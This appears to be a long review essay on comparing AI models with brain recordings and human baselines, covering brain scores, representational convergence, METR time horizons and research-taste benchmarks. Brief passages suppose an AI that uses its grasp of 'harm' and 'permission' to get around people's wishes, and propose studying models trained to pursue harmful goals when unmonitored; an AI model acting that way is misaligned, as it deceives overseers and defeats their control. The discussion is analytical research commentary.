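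Neurons from one monkey predicted those of another about equally well in both directions, so a small sample of neurons doesn't by itself create a lopsided result. This makes it less likely that the neurons predicted the model's units badly only because electrodes record so few neurons. The units they couldn't predict may still correspond to activity elsewhere in the monkey's brain, since the recordings covered only the IT cortex.

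The units that the neurons could predict were also more relevant to behaviour, and they generalised across species. This suggests that only part of each network resembles the monkey's visual system. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* describes a way of training networks that makes the two directions roughly symmetric, so the mismatch isn't inevitable.

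### The case for a real resemblance

Defenders of brain scores have tried to show that the correlations aren't a statistical accident. Parra compared 19 language models with fMRI recordings from six people. The correlations survived when Parra compressed each recording from about 200,000 numbers to 50, so they didn't depend on fitting an enormous number of voxels. Parra also found support from two measures that don't rely on regression. Centred kernel alignment compares how two systems arrange the same stimuli relative to each other. Gromov-Wasserstein distance is based on the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set.

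One control used three transformers trained on proteins instead of text. They had a similar design to the text models and learned the same way, by filling in missing parts of a sequence, but they showed no resemblance to the brain. This is evidence against the idea that any trained transformer will get a high score.

Parra's result doesn't address the criticism by Feghhi and colleagues, though. Parra used 243 sentences from the same passage recordings they had criticised, and describes the test as five 80/20 splits without mentioning whether sentences from one passage stayed together. Removing the models' information about word position lowered the scores by up to 0.4. Parra interprets this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but the scores would also fall if they came largely from position. The protein models rule out one trivial explanation, but sentence length, position and individual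 words could still explain the scores.

The method is easier to defend if, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes, a model counts as matching the brain when it differs from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. This standard is separate from the noise ceiling, which normally reflects how consistently one brain responds to the same stimulus. Suppose the ceiling is 0.8, but the best prediction of one person's brain activity from another's reaches only 0.6. A model that reaches 0.6 then predicts that person's activity as well as another person's brain does. To reach 0.8, it would have to reproduce that person's individual quirks.

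The standard can also reveal weaknesses in models that look good by other measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) examined how well each visual region in one brain matches every region in another, and whether models reproduce the same pattern. Models that were practically tied on ordinary scores differed sharply on this test. Höfling et al. conclude that an ordinary score may be enough to choose a model for predicting neural activity, but that claiming a model computes in a similar way to the brain requires stronger evidence.

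### Whether prediction explains anything

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that passed all of these tests would explain how the brain works. The question has become more pressing now that several groups train large networks directly on brain recordings. In March 2026, for instance, Meta released one that predicts brain responses to almost any sight or sound. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin" of human neural activity that lets researchers test theories without human subjects.

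Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body as well. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, debated these questions in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026 (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). The answers matter because several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that such models will keep improving with more data. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, had raised much the same question about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind systems such as ChatGPT.

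A method can predict something accurately without explaining it. A tide table predicts high water very accurately from past patterns, but someone could use it for a lifetime without learning that the moon causes tides. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that prediction alone, including the kind Brain-Score measures, can't replace explanation. To find causes, researchers have to intervene in a system's parts and see which relationships still hold.

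Researchers can already use a vision network to design an image that should make a certain neuron fire strongly, then show the image to an animal. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report that networks which predict neurons well vary dramatically in how well they can be used to control those neurons. If two networks have equal prediction scores but only one can be used to drive the neuron, the scores don't capture an important difference.

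A model that predicts brain activity well is easier to experiment on than a brain. Researchers can switch off any unit, rerun the same sentence a thousand times and change what the model learned from. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but thinks that perturbing them, as biologists do with fruit flies, will bring neuroscience closer to an explanation. This hope seems reasonable, provided that researchers check the results in real brains. The argument supports using the models as scientific instruments, which can be very useful without working the way the brain does.

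### Checking a reported score

If a company announces that its new model "explains 90% of the brain's response to language", the 90% is almost certainly a share of the noise ceiling, so readers need to know both the raw correlation and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.32, the raw correlation would be 0.29, which would explain about 8% of the variation in the signal. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates the score. If the true ceiling were 0.4, the same raw correlation would give a score of 72%.

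The reliability of a score also depends on how the researchers chose the test data. They should have held out whole passages or stories, and testing on new people or a different kind of text is even better. If the paper doesn't describe how they split the data into training and test sets, there is little reason to trust the score. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies as using random splits, and only one of them clearly said so.

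A good study also reports how well simple features and an untrained copy of the network do on the same test. Simple features include sentence length, position and word rate for text, and loudness for speech. The useful figure is how much the trained model adds to all of these baselines combined, which may be a small part of the headline score. *Back to the Feature* makes the related criticism that a single score doesn't show which parts of the model produce it.

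The number of attempts behind a result also matters. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and picking the best one after looking at the test data inflates the score. Hadidi and colleagues also picked layers this way, to match the earlier study, but they gave their simple baselines the same number of attempts and found nearly identical results when they chose on separate data. The number of people and the choice of brain regions matter too, since a result from five people in regions selected for their response to sentences may not extend to the rest of the brain.

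If the company claims that the model works like a brain, not just that it predicts brain activity, the study should compare the model with a second person's brain and test prediction in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. The claim is weaker if very different models get the same score.

The score is evidence that AI is near human level, for example at all work done on a computer, only if a model far below that level would be less likely to get the same score. GPT2-XL reached the ceiling on one dataset, even though it could do hardly any of that work.

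## Asking whether a more brain-like model is more capable or safer

Even a sound brain score is not evidence about risk without a further argument. In *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* (2026), the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig calls commercial AI "profoundly brain-like" and takes this to confirm both its abilities and its dangers. The same reasoning can lead people to conclude from a poor match with the brain that AI is far from human ability. Some people find the resemblance reassuring, because a system that represents the world as we do might share our values or at least be easier to understand.

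### Vision models that passed the peak

For some years, better vision models were more brain-like. Around 2013, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects had units that responded much like neurons in monkey IT cortex. A later comparison found a correlation of 0.92 between how well a network predicted those neurons and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) mention in a footnote to *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the correlation was already weaker among the best networks.

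A study of 135 networks, using recordings from two monkeys, found that the more accurate networks tended to be worse at predicting how the neurons responded. Each monkey had seen only 14 images, though at many positions, and the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces. But three older datasets showed the same trend. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, say the decline begins at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at recognising objects, predicted responses in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex only about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

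The accurate networks seem to have found ways of recognising objects that people don't use. In an online game, players marked the parts of each picture that helped them identify the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other cues, such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the networks predicted IT neurons better without losing accuracy. A network can therefore be both accurate and brain-like, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce one that is.

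Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a levelling-off instead of a fall. They evaluated over 600 networks that they had trained under controlled conditions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of scale from other differences. They measured neural similarity across several visual areas, and behavioural similarity by whether a network confused the same objects as primates do. The results fit two curves:

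neural similarity = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

behavioural similarity = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

Here C is training compute in units of 10^13 FLOP, and 1 is a perfect match. The curves give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10^23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the networks they trained. As training compute grows, behavioural similarity approaches 1 very slowly and never quite reaches it. Reaching even 0.9 would take around 10^32 FLOP, several million times as much as GPT-4's training, though that multiple is very rough because the exponent is rounded.

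A follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), found the same levelling-off in eight datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of human brain recording. Networks with very different designs had similar scores. Training a network partly on brain recordings still raised its score in most cases, but the largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the regression between the network and the brain. Fitting the regression doesn't change the network, so a newer paper may report a higher score only because neuroscientists had more data.

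The level of the plateau also depends on what the animal is doing. Most benchmarks use recordings from animals or people who are just looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) found that 38 networks predicted IT neurons slightly worse when monkeys had to use the pictures in a task than when they just looked at them.

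Sometimes a network differs from the brain because it lacks one of the brain's errors. After people watch stripes drift to the right for 30 seconds, a stationary object looks slightly further left than it is. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) found a matching shift in monkey IT cortex but none in the artificial networks they tested, including ones designed for video. Before any stripes appeared, the researchers could read an object's horizontal position more accurately from one of these networks (a correlation of 0.84 with the true position) than from the recorded neurons (about 0.60). Making the network more brain-like in this respect would make it worse at locating objects.

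### Language models that outgrew the language network

Language models show a similar pattern during training. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight models of different sizes through 34 stages of training on about 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with the brain's language network, a set of mostly left-sided regions that respond to language but barely to arithmetic or music. They kept whole topics or stories out of the data used to fit the regression, which avoids the leak that inflated earlier scores.

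The models' similarity to the brain stayed near its starting level for the first 128 million training tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. Grammatical ability followed much the same course, while world knowledge and commonsense reasoning kept improving long afterwards. At first, models that were better at predicting the next word were also more similar to the brain, but this relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens. Model size did not reliably predict similarity either.

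People with damage confined to the language network can lose much of their language and still reason and do mathematics, so a model's similarity to that network was unlikely to track its progress in those skills. The scores also levelled off below the noise ceiling, which means there was still brain activity left for the models to match.

Several later results agree. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, but that 1 billion is too few. Compressing the models damaged their grammar and their handling of longer passages without consistently lowering the brain score. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that a model began to predict the left side of the brain better than the right at about the time it learned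 to write well-formed sentences. Its scores in school mathematics and commonsense reasoning did not follow that pattern.

Results may differ outside the language network. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Models that produced more original ideas were more similar to two brain networks involved in creativity, and larger models were more similar to one of them. Both relationships weakened once the models began writing their answers. A model trained on step-by-step reasoning was negatively aligned with the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas, so even here some useful training made a model less similar to the brain.

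Some evidence also suggests that similarity to the brain helps produce ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models altered to be less similar to brain recordings while keeping their general ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that went through a comparable process but kept the similarity. Training on brain data often improved performance, and *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports gains on tasks involving meaning. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they mostly concern language skills, which brain scores already seemed to track.

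### What a plateau does to the argument

AlKhamissi's models had about the same brain score after 8 billion tokens as after 300 billion, although they had learned far more by the end. A given score is about equally likely at either stage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the score alone can't show which stage a model has reached. Nor does a high score show that a model is near human level, because the score can level off long before the model is good at reasoning.

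The converse fails because a model can keep improving after its similarity stops rising. EVA-02 outperformed people at a task, but an older network with the same similarity score did not. If similarity falls among the most accurate networks, as Linsley and colleagues found, a lower score could be weak evidence of higher accuracy.

A score far below the plateau is more informative, since it suggests that a language model hasn't yet learned grammar, though anyone can also find that out by reading a paragraph of its output.

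### Do capable models converge?

The reassuring argument needs capable systems to end up with roughly our concepts, but it does not need similarity to keep rising with ability. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect this. It proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner should work out what casts them.

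Their main explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to separate cats from cars can use almost any difference between them, but one that also has to describe, count and locate them has fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They prove a version of this for an idealised world and for networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. Such a network learns to make the similarity of two things, a and b, equal to the following quantity, up to a constant:

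similarity = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If kites and string occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8, or about 2.1. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text will get the same number if each picture and each text captures everything about the event it records. Real pictures and texts don't capture everything, since no caption fully conveys a solar eclipse and it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech".

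To test real models, Huh and colleagues measured how often two models treat the same items as most alike. Suppose a vision model finds the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a beagle, and a language model finds the ten captions nearest to the beagle's caption. If two of the ten match, the score for the beagle is 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were also more like one another. Models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them, which is direct evidence that a machine can learn a human-like concept without seeing.

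*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Many similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to remove any real correspondence and measured how much similarity remained.

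After this correction, the trend in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart items were. Little of that match is due to chance, because unrelated models would score only 1% with ten neighbours and 1,001 items. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but concedes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

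*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more serious objection for anyone interested in how AI systems will behave. It reports that language models represent their inputs similarly but differ in how they turn those inputs into answers. It also reports that untrained models are more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and concludes that learning drives models apart. That comparison is weak because it relies on centred kernel alignment. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried this measure on brain data, it gave similar scores for real text and random strings of tokens, and ranked untrained models above trained ones. The finding that models differ in how they produce answers doesn't depend on the comparison with untrained models.

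Models could converge with each other without converging with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that if brains share the same representation, the hypothesis predicts that larger models should match brain data better. The plateaus count against that prediction, at least for the visual cortex and the language network. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build human-like systems, so some of the resemblance may reflect those choices rather than the structure of the world. They also don't expect systems built for a single purpose to converge.

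### Shared concepts and opposite goals

If the hypothesis is right and future models divide up the world much as we do, they could still have different goals from ours. A customs officer and a smuggler looking at the same lorry both notice the false floor, the spare tyre and the driver's nerves, and both know which hiding place a tired inspector would miss. Their representations of the lorry might match almost perfectly, even though the officer wants to find the package and the smuggler wants it to get through.

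A smuggler who knows what looks suspicious is more dangerous than one who doesn't, because he is harder to catch. Similarly, an AI system with a good grasp of what people mean by "harm" or "permission" could use it to respect their wishes or to get around them. The brain scores in common use come mostly from people and monkeys looking at pictures or following a story, so they provide very little evidence about what a system is trying to achieve.

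Shared concepts could still make a system easier to understand. If a model has something close to our concept of deception, researchers have a better chance of finding it and noticing when it is active. But this benefit depends on finding the concept inside the model, and a high average similarity over thousands of pictures doesn't show where it is.

Human-like values would not be enough for safety either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. It proposes copying particular useful properties of the brain rather than all of it.

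### Using neuroscience to make AI safer

Mineault and colleagues review proposals that range from simulating whole brains to training AI systems on brain recordings. The proposal with the most concrete evidence is about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that hardly affect people but make a network fail. Since primates largely resist these changes, a network that imitates their neurons might resist them too. In one earlier study, training a network to match 188 neurons from monkey IT cortex raised its accuracy on adversarial examples by about 10 to 21 percentage points.

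To see how far this could go, they ran a simulation with a robust network in place of the brain. At the smallest dataset size, a second network trained in the ordinary way got 45% right under attack. Training it to match the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%, but training it directly on adversarial examples raised it to 68%. Using both methods added at most one percentage point to the better result, about as much as doubling the compute might. Brain data may well make networks more robust, but adversarial training is already available to developers and works better.

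Other proposals apply neuroscience techniques to AI, which could help researchers inspect a system even if it works nothing like a human brain. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same test to pick out 128 language units in each model.

The proposal most relevant to values is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that the brain reduces as it learns. If researchers knew what leads most people to care about others, they might be able to build something similar into an AI system. Matching a network to the visual cortex would not explain why people care about others. Mineault and colleagues describe many of the proposals as embryonic.

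### Results that would make similarity informative

To use brain similarity as evidence of ability, researchers would need a measure that keeps rising among models whose scores on current similarity measures have levelled off. It would also have to predict those models' performance on new tasks better than their size, training compute and existing test results do. The work on creative thinking is a possible start, but it covers only one kind of task.

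The most useful experiment for assessing risk would compare equally capable models, including some that developers had deliberately trained to pursue harmful goals when there was no sign of monitoring. Researchers would measure each model's similarity to the brain first, then its behaviour in new situations. If 80% of the well-behaved models and 40% of the harmful ones had high similarity scores, a high score would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of good behaviour. Researchers would also test whether increasing a model's similarity to the brain improved its behaviour, and whether the improvement disappeared when they trained the model on brain recordings paired with the wrong sentences.

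## Comparing people and models on the same tasks

Instead of looking for signs of the brain inside a model, researchers can give people and the model the same work and compare the results. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A comparison with people takes five steps:

1. Choose tasks that represent the ability in question.
2. Recruit people to attempt them, which gives the human baseline.
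3. Set the time limit, the tools and the pay.
4. Score people and models by the same rule.
5. State which tasks and which people the result covers.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

In 2025 Epoch AI brought about 40 mathematicians and strong students to MIT, split them into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, so whether it exceeded human level depends on whether that means the average team or all eight teams combined. The teams would presumably have done better with a week to work.

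Many benchmarks don't report enough for a reader to notice such choices. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks that mostly test models on pictures and text together. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. Someone who glimpses a crowded photograph and someone who can zoom in for ten minutes will give very different answers to "how many people are wearing hats?", and a published human score could come from either.

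*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

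### Whether the tasks represent the ability

A good human baseline doesn't help if the tasks are a poor sample of the ability the benchmark is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers intend. They developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model is a similar case.

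*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. One is content validity, or whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A multiple-choice medical exam, for example, doesn't test whether someone can get a clear history from a frightened patient. Researchers can also check whether scores correlate with other tests of the same ability, and less with tests of different abilities. If a "reasoning" score rises and falls with a vocabulary score, it may be measuring how much the model has read.

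AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Independent checks of benchmarks are fairly new and not very reassuring. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, verified one and found three flawed (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The other four didn't provide enough information to judge.

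A flawed benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 95%.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known time horizons, usually for a success rate of 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

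probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(horizon / task length)))

The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and b = 0.7, an invented but plausible value, the curve gives:

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is 2 hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Neither figure measures how long the model can work without help or how long it takes to finish a task. METR says that agents (models that work through many steps with tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

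A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first graph, from March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR published results from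 a suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### How far to trust the horizon

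The estimates became very uncertain as models approached the limit of what METR's earlier task suite could measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. From May 2026 it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable, so it needed longer tasks.

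The human times also have problems. METR leaves out people who failed, so a task that one person finished in two hours counts as two hours long even if two others gave up after four. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. That would make the horizons too long. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows whether they cancel.

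A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so the error would shift a forecast by only about that long. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. ErnestScribbler notes that it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

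Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models made the easier increase in about 2023 and 2024, so the graph probably overstates progress in those years more than in 2026.

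The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a program can usually check the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. The ratios were 133 and 177 when the comparison used the 26.7 hours extrapolated for the best models of September, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

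Much of the gap shown by those ratios may come from the 80% threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon at perhaps three hours, which is 15 times their 80% horizon. In the table above, the 50% horizon is only four times the 80% horizon. Requests that nobody could fulfil would produce this pattern. If 15% of the requests at every length are impossible or too vague, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam also discusses this objection. His comparison is still a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's work, and METR warns against that reading too.

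### One model, two verdicts

Results from late 2026 on two other benchmarks look contradictory. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The other benchmark, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), gives agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings. At launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of them. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

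| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Research-level mathematics problem | Paid freelance project |
| Scoring | Automatic check of the answer | People compare the result with a professional's |
| Best score in 2025 | about 5% (July) | 2.5% (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not compared here | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is therefore far above human level at Tier 4 problems and below it at these freelance projects. Very few mathematicians could solve most of Tier 4, because the problems come from many specialised fields and even a leading number theorist may know little topology. But a competent animator can make a 30-second product video in which the label on the bottle stays the same.

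The length of the projects doesn't explain the difference. The median project in the original index took the freelancer about 11.5 hours. If METR's horizon of about a working week applied to such projects, GPT-6 Astra should have completed more than half of them. Unlike a mathematics problem, a client's brief omits much of the necessary information, and the result has to look right to a person instead of matching a single right answer. Developers can also train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding correct solutions, which is harder to do for work that depends on taste, such as designing a kitchen layout.

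The percentages also differ in what would count as human level. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with the finished work of a paid professional, so that work scores 100% by definition. A second, equally good freelancer given the same brief would win only half the time if the judges never called a tie. Ties count in the agent's favour, so the right benchmark for an ordinary professional is probably between 50% and 100%. At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 is below that range, but it may be a good deal closer to an average freelancer than a 59% failure rate suggests.

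### Choosing experiments

People who expect AI to speed up its own development want to know whether models can decide which experiments are worth running. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability on eight problems in AI research. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, with at least two on each problem. Experts and models could only describe experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out. Both had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

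The main result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. If an expert's best score took 40 hours, a model with that multiplier would reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain margin. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each problem and averaged the model's six attempts, which favours the experts. But the experts had no AI help, which many researchers now use to plan experiments. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

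Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The ratio of their final scores to the experts', regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. These rates can differ because the last improvements take the longest. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 1.0 after 20 hours is twice as fast, but its score at 20 hours is only 11% higher than the expert's.

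The problems had quick feedback and clear scores, and models have done worse on tasks where judgment is harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. They estimated that human researchers would match the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the more creative tests.

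Some of these tests score models against human opinion, so they can't show that a model is better than people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models by how closely their research proposals match what human researchers went on to publish. Models fell well short, especially on concrete methods, but a model that proposed a better experiment than anyone ran would score lower for it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided that problem by having a separate agent attempt all 415 experiments that six models proposed. Other models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The proposing models' first choices were better than a random pick, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than taking the first experiment on the list. The study included no human researchers, so it doesn't show whether people would have chosen better.

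### Attempts at an overall verdict

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to reduce such a mixed record to one number in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and vision, using a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

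The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Someone who couldn't remember anything from one day to the next would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics. Adding the scores lets high marks elsewhere make up for the zero in memory, whereas multiplying them, as one might if every ability were indispensable, would give a total of zero. Full marks in mathematics required only the level of a well-educated adult, which is far below that of a research mathematician, so GPT-5 could get them at about the time when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 5%.

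In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They think general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, and that critics demand things no person has, such as perfection or expertise in every field. They also point to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one version, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

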